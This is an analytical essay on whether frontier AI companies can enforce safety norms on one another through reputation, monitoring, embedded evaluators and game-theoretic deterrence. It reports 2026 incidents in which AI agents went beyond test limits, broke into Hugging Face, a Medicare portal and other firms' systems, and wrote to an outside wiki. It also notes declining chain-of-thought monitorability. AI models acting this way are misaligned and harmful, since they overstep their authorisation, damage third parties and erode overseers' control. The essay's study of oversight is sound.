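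Thomas wrote in April 2026 that every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to the Forum. He must have meant American labs, because no leading Chinese developer was a founder or joined in 2024. He calls the Forum a "proto-SRO", an early form of the self-regulatory organisations that police American finance. His model is FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and can fine them or bar them from the business. The law requires brokers to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it.

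The Forum has none of these powers. A company that left or was expelled could keep training and selling models as before. It would lose access to the Forum's discussions and perhaps some goodwill with officials and customers. By contrast, a dealer expelled from the diamond club lost his place in the market where he made his living.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of at least ten AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. That day's list of signatories, copied in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total had reached 1,324.

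The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI said it hoped to help develop the tools, in a statement included in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

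The letter may help form the kind of norm McAdams describes, which people enforce through esteem. An OpenAI researcher who privately worried about the pace of development can now see that hundreds of people at rival companies share the concern.

But the letter did not ask any company to slow down, so nobody can breach it. The policy expert Peter Wildeford told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories don't want a pause, and The Decoder observes that they disagree among themselves. Anthropic's staff made up almost half of the first day's list, and nearly a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared for their careers. If so, the norm against embarrassing one's employer was still stronger than the new norm.

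The letter's signatories also don't seem to believe the companies can solve the problem by themselves. They say every company faces pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask a government for help.

### Who holds the reputation

Frontier AI developers are companies, whereas the ranchers and most of the whaling captains and diamond dealers in the earlier cases were individuals. A rancher who cheated his neighbour had to face him at the next round-up. When a company breaks an agreement, the manager who made the decision may have left by the time anyone finds out, and may be working for one of the companies that would have to punish the breach.

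Companies have one advantage here, which is that they can outlive their founders, as Greif's medieval cities outlived their merchants. A company that expects to be in business in thirty years should care more about its reputation than a manager who plans to leave in two. But somebody has to act on that interest, and the people in charge change. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gave up day-to-day control of it in August 2026. That autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would bring in investors who had no part in its earlier promises.

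Rapid growth also reduces the share of a company's staff who remember its past. According to Zeki's figures, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year and OpenAI's by about 97 per cent. Even if nobody leaves, those rates mean that at least three in five of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, and about half of OpenAI's, have been there for less than a year. SignalFire finds that the labs now have many of the departments of a large technology company, with a higher proportion of staff in recruitment, finance and law. In such an organisation, one employee's shame at a breach may not spread to many others.

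Staff and companies can respond to the same event in opposite ways. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist similar pressure. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. If those reports were right, the companies saw a business opportunity in a refusal that these employees treated as a norm worth defending.

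Personal feuds further complicate these ties. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, claiming that they had abandoned the company's charitable mission. A feud can raise the chance that breaches are detected, because enemies have good reason to look for them and publicise them. It also makes accusations less believable, because everyone knows the accuser has a grudge. Doug Heinz's hot temper had a similar effect on his campaign against Ellis.

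### Ellickson's definition, point by point

Staff and companies meet Ellickson's three requirements for a close-knit group to different degrees.

| Requirement | Ranchers in Shasta County | Staff of the American AI companies | The companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing dealings | Neighbours for decades who exchange many kinds of favour | Likely to meet again as colleagues or at conferences | Long-term rivals, with some large supply contracts |
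| Power over each other | Can withhold help, spread gossip or harm animals | Can refuse to work with someone, or leave an employer | Little to withhold, except where one supplies another |
| Information | Can see whose cattle are in the field | Hear about other labs from friends and former colleagues | Depend on what rivals publish and what recruits reveal |

Researchers at the American companies, especially those who work on safety, come fairly close to being an intermediate-knit group, like the commuters who queue with colleagues. The companies themselves don't, mainly because they have little power over one another. They have continuing contact from years of competing for the same customers, but they don't exchange favours that they could withdraw. A company that the others shunned could still buy chips and sell to the public. Google and Meta would be especially hard to discipline because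 they also have income from large advertising businesses.

American developers' ties to Chinese developers are weaker still. Chinese researchers attend some of the same conferences, but the four companies with the most signatories on "Pacing the Frontier" were all American, as were all the Forum's members when it last expanded, in 2024. An American developer that wanted to punish Moonshot or Z.ai for a reckless release would have even less to withhold from them than from its American rivals.

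## What norms the developers have, and what follows a breach

Ellickson studied the ranchers by comparing what they said with what they did, then looking at what they punished. An assessor can study the AI companies the same way. Five of their practices might be norms: publishing a safety policy, testing models before release, publishing a system card (a report on a new model's abilities, risks and test results, also called a model card), reporting incidents, and holding back a model that seems unsafe.

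### Promises and compliance

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to run a copy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. Neither set of promises included a penalty for breaking them.

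*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately answered them for every company, using what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. These six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten companies averaged 41 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.

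The companies did best where compliance suited them anyway. All sixteen described what their models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

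These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The companies had promised to publish information about only one of the eight commitments, and a company that guards its weights well has some reason not to explain how. Some scores may be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with the charity Thorn, although encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. No one scored the companies before 2023, so the study can't show whether the promises changed their behaviour. The Forum's members may score well because they put pressure on each other, or just because companies with large safety teams tend to join and to publish more.

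Compliance with the Seoul promise was patchier. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories missing from the list include France's Mistral and China's Z.ai, which signed as Zhipu, its old name. There is no sign that the other signatories responded. Nine of the twelve policies set conditions for stopping a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. xAI's and Amazon's policies set conditions for stopping a release but not for stopping development. California now requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, so their continued compliance is no longer good evidence of a norm.

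Testing before release is more firmly established. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's testers access to major new models before release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that outside testing is now standard at the major labs and that releasing a model without any testing would be "insane", but he doubts that the tests have any force.

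A company can also keep testing but do less of it. Thomas reports that OpenAI responded to competition by cutting the time it spent on testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. Rivals would notice if a company skipped testing altogether, but they can't easily tell how long it tested.

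### Two missing system cards

In 2025 two companies released leading models without system cards, which gave the others a chance to punish them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it 22 days later. Google said the release had been experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Policy researchers were not persuaded, since anyone could already use the model, and they called the six-page card thin. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul, which Google denied. Journalists, researchers and politicians made most of the complaints, and rival developers mostly did not join them.

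xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card at all. This time, employees of rival companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless. He conceded that the other companies' practices had problems too, but said that they at least did something to assess safety and wrote up the results. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It had not published the results.

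xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release, and has published cards for later models, including Grok 4.1. Google published one for Gemini 3 Pro on the day it came out that November. The criticism may have helped, but both companies had another reason to improve. New European rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. Google had just signed the EU's code of practice, and xAI had signed its chapter on safety. xAI's customers don't seem to have minded the missing card much. Five days after the release, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

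Of the five practices, publishing a system card comes closest to passing Ellickson's test, because people in the group did punish a company that failed to do it. But only individual employees punished it, and only by expressing disapproval. Like the whalers' standards as Deal describes them, the norm is also vague enough to leave room for argument about whether a company has broken it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card in April 2025, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A company can excuse itself by labeling its own model "experimental" or "not frontier".

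Reporting incidents is a newer practice. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found cases of its models going beyond the limits of a test. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents a few days earlier. No developer is known to have punished another for concealing an incident, so it is too early to call reporting a norm.

### Why the companies paused in 2026

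Holding back an unsafe model is the hardest of the five practices, because a company can lose its lead by doing so. There were few clear examples before 2026, and then several came within about two months.

- **August, OpenAI.** After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It held up its largest planned training run until 28 August.
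- **August, Anthropic.** Its models had broken into outside companies' systems during hacking tests. It halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.
- **September, OpenAI.** After further incidents, it said it would pause other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards.
- **September, OpenAI again.** The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

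The simplest explanation for the three pauses in training is that each company was alarmed by something its own models had done. Each mainly stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. That was sensible, but it doesn't show that other developers would have punished a company for carrying on.

OpenAI also had officials to worry about. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that the federal government intervened twice within five weeks in mid-2026 to restrict or delay new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says state attorneys general had already obtained commitments from OpenAI about how it made safety decisions. In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". The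 lawsuit came too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could presumably already see the risk of being sued.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also has a commercial explanation, since businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. A norm may have added to these pressures, but the OpenAI decisions can be explained without one. Better evidence of a norm would be a company that held back without having had an accident, or one that suffered for refusing to.

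### A pledge and its copy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that every frontier developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack suggested that a more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

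He proposed three steps. Each company would admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees, who would check whether it followed its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this step let others watch Anthropic but did not slow it down. Slowing down depended on rivals, who would need an antitrust waiver before they could agree on a pace.

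Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Nobody had ordered him to. A norm based on esteem might begin this way, when one company claims credit for a good practice and its closest rival doesn't want to look worse. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also supported the essay, but praising someone else's essay doesn't commit a company to anything.

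On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people interviewed for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

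Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

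| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, though a second assessment is under discussion |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
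| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI gives its evaluators considerable access, including to source code and unreleased models. But thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that this falls well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave each evaluator different terms. OpenAI may still expand the scheme, since it and Transluce plan a longer assessment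 with broader access in early 2027.

When OpenAI announced the agreements, it linked them to the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September and didn't mention Altman's pledge. So politics may better explain what OpenAI delivered, even if a norm explains why he made the pledge.

Anthropic has come closer to doing what it promised, but only METR has the fullest access. Anthropic funds the work of another evaluator, Accenture, and already runs a joint business with it, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

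The reaction to OpenAI's narrower scheme resembled the reaction to Grok 4, except that the most prominent critics were three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. METR accepted the smaller assignment. If it had refused in protest, it would have learned less about OpenAI's models.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI and some steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. The company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

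According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a secondhand account, Amodei said that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay. If so, the delay is the best evidence so far that a developer will hold back without a recent incident to prompt it. But Anthropic was also campaigning for a law and wanted to show that its proposals were practical, so the delay may have been partly meant to persuade Congress.

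Amodei called giving up six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a third of the four-month lead that Epoch estimated the best closed models had over open-weight ones. The 14-day wait is a much smaller concession, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI reached a critical level after six more generations of models, he calculates, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

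Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose about 8 per cent that morning, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to harm Anthropic much. If they were right, the extra gain from breaking the norm, T − 1 in the earlier model, was small, and a company can keep such a norm even when it has little punishment to fear. Anthropic's restraint here is therefore little guide to what it would do if holding back meant losing the race.

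Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google had never promised to slow down, so it broke no agreement. But if holding back were already a norm, at least one other developer should have treated the releases as a breach, and there is no sign that any did.

### What the companies can do to each other

#### Criticism

Criticising a rival takes only a few minutes, but outsiders may put it down to competition, as Barak evidently feared. Criticising one's own employer is riskier. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that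 former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whether or not he is right about the dismissals, such fear discourages the people who know most about a company's breaches from speaking up.

#### Lost recruits

When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This sanction would avoid the second-order problem, because Anthropic gains an employee by imposing it. However, the only evidence comes from Amodei, who gives no figures. thezvi also suspects that some candidates mention a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits care about. Candidates can also react only to practices they know about, so a hidden breach would go unpunished.

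#### Withdrawn access or cooperation

The companies do a few useful things for each other that they could stop doing in response to a breach. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and relaxed some safeguards to make this possible, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Each found some weaknesses in the other's models. If one company refused further testing because the other had behaved recklessly, both would lose safety information, and the reckless company might be glad to have one fewer critic.

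Cutting off a rival's access to a product would hurt more. Anthropic did this to OpenAI in August 2025, after accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaking Claude's terms of service. But the dispute was commercial, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. A company that did the same over a safety breach would give up a paying customer, and the offender could use its own models instead. If several companies acted together, they would also risk an antitrust case.

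#### Lobbying for rules

Developers can also ask the state to punish conduct that they can't punish themselves. The Next Web reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier models over five weeks in mid-2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under government oversight, and Altman wanted an international forum that could withhold access to models and markets.

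This resembles the petition to close the range in Shasta County, which would have changed the law for every rancher to deal with Frank Ellis. Rules would bind the companies that asked for them as well as the reckless ones. The largest companies could comply most easily because they already have the lawyers and security staff, and critics suspect they want rules partly to keep smaller competitors out. The threat of a closure worked on Ellis because the county supervisors had the power to carry it out. An AI developer that threatens a rival with regulation has to persuade a legislature first, and the rival can lobby against it.

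## Whether developers can see each other's breaches

In the earlier model, q is the chance that the other side catches a given round of cheating. Among AI developers, q depends heavily on what kind of conduct a norm covers. Employees of rival companies could criticise xAI over Grok 4 because anyone could see that the system card was missing. If xAI had quietly cut a test short, they would not have known to criticise it.

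### What a rival can observe

Everyone can see releases, prices and published test results. Rivals can also buy access to a released model and test it themselves.

Large data centres are partly visible. They need land, building permits and a connection to the power grid, and satellites can photograph them. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate how much power a site draws and roughly how many chips it holds. But they can't see what the chips are doing. A building looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers.

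Developers can see almost nothing of their rivals' training methods, skipped tests, security failures or internal use of unreleased models. OpenAI (2026) said that one of the models responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype it had never intended to release, so no rival could have bought and tested it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged inside the company in May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, so competitors had little chance of spotting the problem.

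### How the 2026 incidents came out

In 2026 four developers acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. None of the companies intended this, so the incidents were failures of care rather than cheating, but they still give some idea of how long a serious failure can stay hidden.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who made it public | Delay |
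|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | In the week to 13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July | 3–9 days (8–14 until OpenAI came forward) |
| OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September | The Australian prime minister | 97 days |
| Three cases at Anthropic | April at the earliest | 30 July | Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest |
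| One case at Meta | By late July | 5 August | Insiders and Meta | At least 5 days |
| Three cases at Google | May | 18 September | Google, after a newspaper asked | 110–140 days |

The attack on Hugging Face became public quickly because the victim detected the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared the same week. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that Hugging Face had not determined which model was responsible, or even whether it was open-weight. Until OpenAI came forward five days later, other developers could not have known whom to punish.

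OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own hacking tests two days later. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and had found all three incidents by 24 July (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The first two victims it reached had noticed nothing. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the outside company whose test environment its models had been using. Irregular had also run tests for Meta and Google, and says it notified all the developers concerned in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

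Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* described the Meta case based on accounts from people familiar with it. Meta acknowledged the incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

Google kept quiet for about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, until the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to tell the public because, it said, no harm had resulted. Google also said that its model had acted appropriately because it stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Three rivals had already admitted similar incidents, but their example was evidently not enough to make Google do the same.

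OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare breach and another four to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later.

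OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that the breach might not have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

Victims don't always want publicity either. The agency's security chief wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The prime minister announced the breach five days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

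OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. To find such incidents, it is searching about 50 petabytes of records with around 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). If OpenAI needs this much effort to learn what its own models did, a rival without the records has almost no chance of finding out.

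All of these incidents left traces on somebody else's computers. So did another case, in which outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then admitted that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A skipped test or a secret training run would leave no such trace. Nobody can estimate q from these incidents either, because the breaches that are still hidden can't be counted.

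In September OpenAI published a reporting framework, promising to disclose incidents within six business days once they are ready for disclosure, or within twelve if they need a minor investigation. These deadlines would not have shortened the eight weeks OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach. The EU's code of practice also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to the authorities rather than the public, so rivals don't see them.

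### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in summer 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether OpenAI's models flattered users, helped people do harm or acted to preserve themselves, and whether they were able to undermine safety tests. A rival's testers might catch a developer that had released a dangerous model or exaggerated how safe it was.

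But tests of public models can't detect what a company does with unreleased ones, so they would not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. The results also go out of date quickly. When the two companies published their findings on 27 August, OpenAI (2025) noted that it had launched GPT-5 since the tests.

Developers give away little by testing each other's models, because a rival can buy access to the same models anyway. Each company does reveal something about how it tests.

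Developers could go further and tell each other about accidents and near misses, one of several forms of cooperation that Felstead (2025) discusses in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Felstead found very few public details of how the Frontier Model Forum's members share information. He also warns that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating even when doing so would clearly make people safer. A company would also have to report its own failures, a step that Google put off.

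### Outsiders and insiders

Embedded evaluators can see much of what mutual testing misses, including skipped tests, the internal use of unreleased models and how managers respond to bad news. What they miss depends largely on where the company lets them look. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The behaviour that led to the attack had begun in May.

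Outsiders can also review a risk assessment that the company wrote itself, as METR did for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). This is less intrusive, but a reviewer who starts from the company's account is less likely to find something the company left out.

Even an evaluator with full access may find it harder to tell whether a model is misbehaving. Many monitoring methods rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI tested Astra, which it released in September, and found a substantial decline in how much this reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour, according to Fortune (2026).

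An evaluator's findings also have to reach someone who can act on them. Irregular knew about Google's incidents in July, but the public did not learn of them until September. The judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model told any trader who asked whether his partner had an unpaid judgment, which an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't do. Outsiders can find government testing just as hard to follow. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that it would test models from Google, xAI and Microsoft before release, then removed the details from its website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported.

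Embedded evaluation puts more commercial secrets at risk than mutual testing does. An evaluator with an employee's access may see a company's plans and unreleased models. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a careless remark could reveal to one company what the other is building.

Whistleblowers are best at exposing deliberate breaches, such as an order to skip a test, because they may know what managers said and did. They can't report a breach that nobody has noticed, and the Medicare breach seems to have gone unnoticed for its first eight weeks. Whistleblowers may also reveal trade secrets along with the misconduct, which gives their employer a reason, or an excuse, to dismiss them.

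### Counting chips

A norm that limits the size or timing of training runs needs a different kind of monitoring, compute accounting, which records who has how many advanced chips and how much computing each training run uses. This could expose a large run during an agreed pause, but it would miss a company that skipped its safety tests or used a better method to build a more capable model from the same computing. Rivals would also learn roughly how big a company's next model will be and when to expect it.

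A company could falsify its records, so some researchers want evidence from the chips. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the fingerprints matched the training runs the company had declared.

The sample can be small. Suppose a company uses 1 per cent of its 100,000 chips for a secret run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the company, because the chance of missing every chip involved is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

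This calculation assumes that inspectors know about all the chips and nobody has tampered with them. Inspectors would miss a training run on smuggled chips. They would also miss security failures and unsafe uses of a model that the company had trained openly. The fingerprints would reveal very little to competitors, but inspectors checking a declared run might need to repeat part of it using the company's data and methods.

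### What an evaluator is worth

Suppose a company that secretly breaks a norm has a 10 per cent chance of being caught each year, and an embedded evaluator would raise that to 50 per cent. Let each round last a year, and let T = 2, so a company earns twice as much by breaking the norm as by keeping it. Under the earlier formula, keeping the norm pays when d ≥ (T − 1)/(T − 1 + q).

- **Without the evaluator**, d must be at least 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.
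- **With the evaluator**, d must be at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

A company with a discount factor of 0.8 would therefore keep the norm only if there were an evaluator. Rearranging the formula gives the largest temptation this company would resist, T − 1 = dq/(1 − d). The evaluator raises it fivefold, from 0.4 to 2.

But this leaves out u, what a company could still earn after the others caught it, which may be high for an AI developer. Including it replaces q with q(1 − u). If u is 0.8, adding the evaluator lowers the threshold only from 0.98 to 0.91, so the company with a discount factor of 0.8 cheats either way. An evaluator is much less useful to a group that can't impose a serious penalty.

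Late detection weakens deterrence too. Google's incidents and the earliest of Anthropic's stayed hidden for three to five months. Epoch estimates that the best closed models are only about four months ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a company could gain a valuable lead and use it before its rivals learned how it had gotten ahead.

### Whether secrets last anyway

Formal monitoring might be unnecessary if AI companies can't keep secrets for long, and some evidence suggests they can't. Staff often move between rivals, and insiders helped bring the Meta case to light. Companies also leak by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public and, five days later, mistakenly released the source code of Claude Code, according to *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026).

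How far leaks can replace monitoring depends on how many people know about a breach. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is 87 per cent. If only ten know, it is just under 10 per cent. A long secret training run would need many staff, so it would probably leak. A manager's decision to cut a test short might involve only a few people, and a company that worries about leaks can restrict information further.

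Leaks also can't reveal failures that the company hasn't found. Anthropic discovered its own incidents by searching its records, and no departing employee could have told a rival about them before that search.

### False alarms

Evidence about a rival developer is often ambiguous. A rival whose new model is unexpectedly good may have broken an agreement to slow down, or may have found a more efficient way to train. If one of its data centres starts drawing more power, the rival may be training in secret or may just have more customers.

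The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem in 1984. In their model, the members of a cartel agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price could mean that someone has cheated or that demand has fallen. Green and Porter showed that the cartel can survive if all its members increase output for a fixed period whenever the price drops below a certain level, then go back to the agreement. Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war punishes innocent firms. The members know this but have to carry out the punishment anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

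The same reasoning can be applied to developers with an evaluator. Suppose q is 0.5, but there is also a 10 per cent chance each year (e = 0.1) that the group wrongly accuses an honest member. Any accusation suspends the agreement for K years, during which nobody gains from it. A suspension costs each member a fraction x = d(1 − dᴷ) of V, the value of the agreement in a normal year, so

V = 1/(1 − d + ex).

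A breach raises the chance of a suspension from e to q. Keeping the norm therefore pays when

T − 1 ≤ (q − e)xV.

With T = 2 and d = 0.9, the suspension must last at least five years. Without false accusations, three years would be enough. The agreement would be worth 10 to each member if it never broke down. It is worth about 7.3 with five-year suspensions, and would be worth about 5.3 if every accusation ended it permanently. Permanent exclusion also deters cheating here, but honest members lose more from it.

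A good evaluator can clear an innocent company as well as catch a guilty one. Clearing the innocent would matter most during a pause in training. A developer that wrongly suspected a rival of training in secret might restart its own training, and the rival would then have a real breach to respond to.

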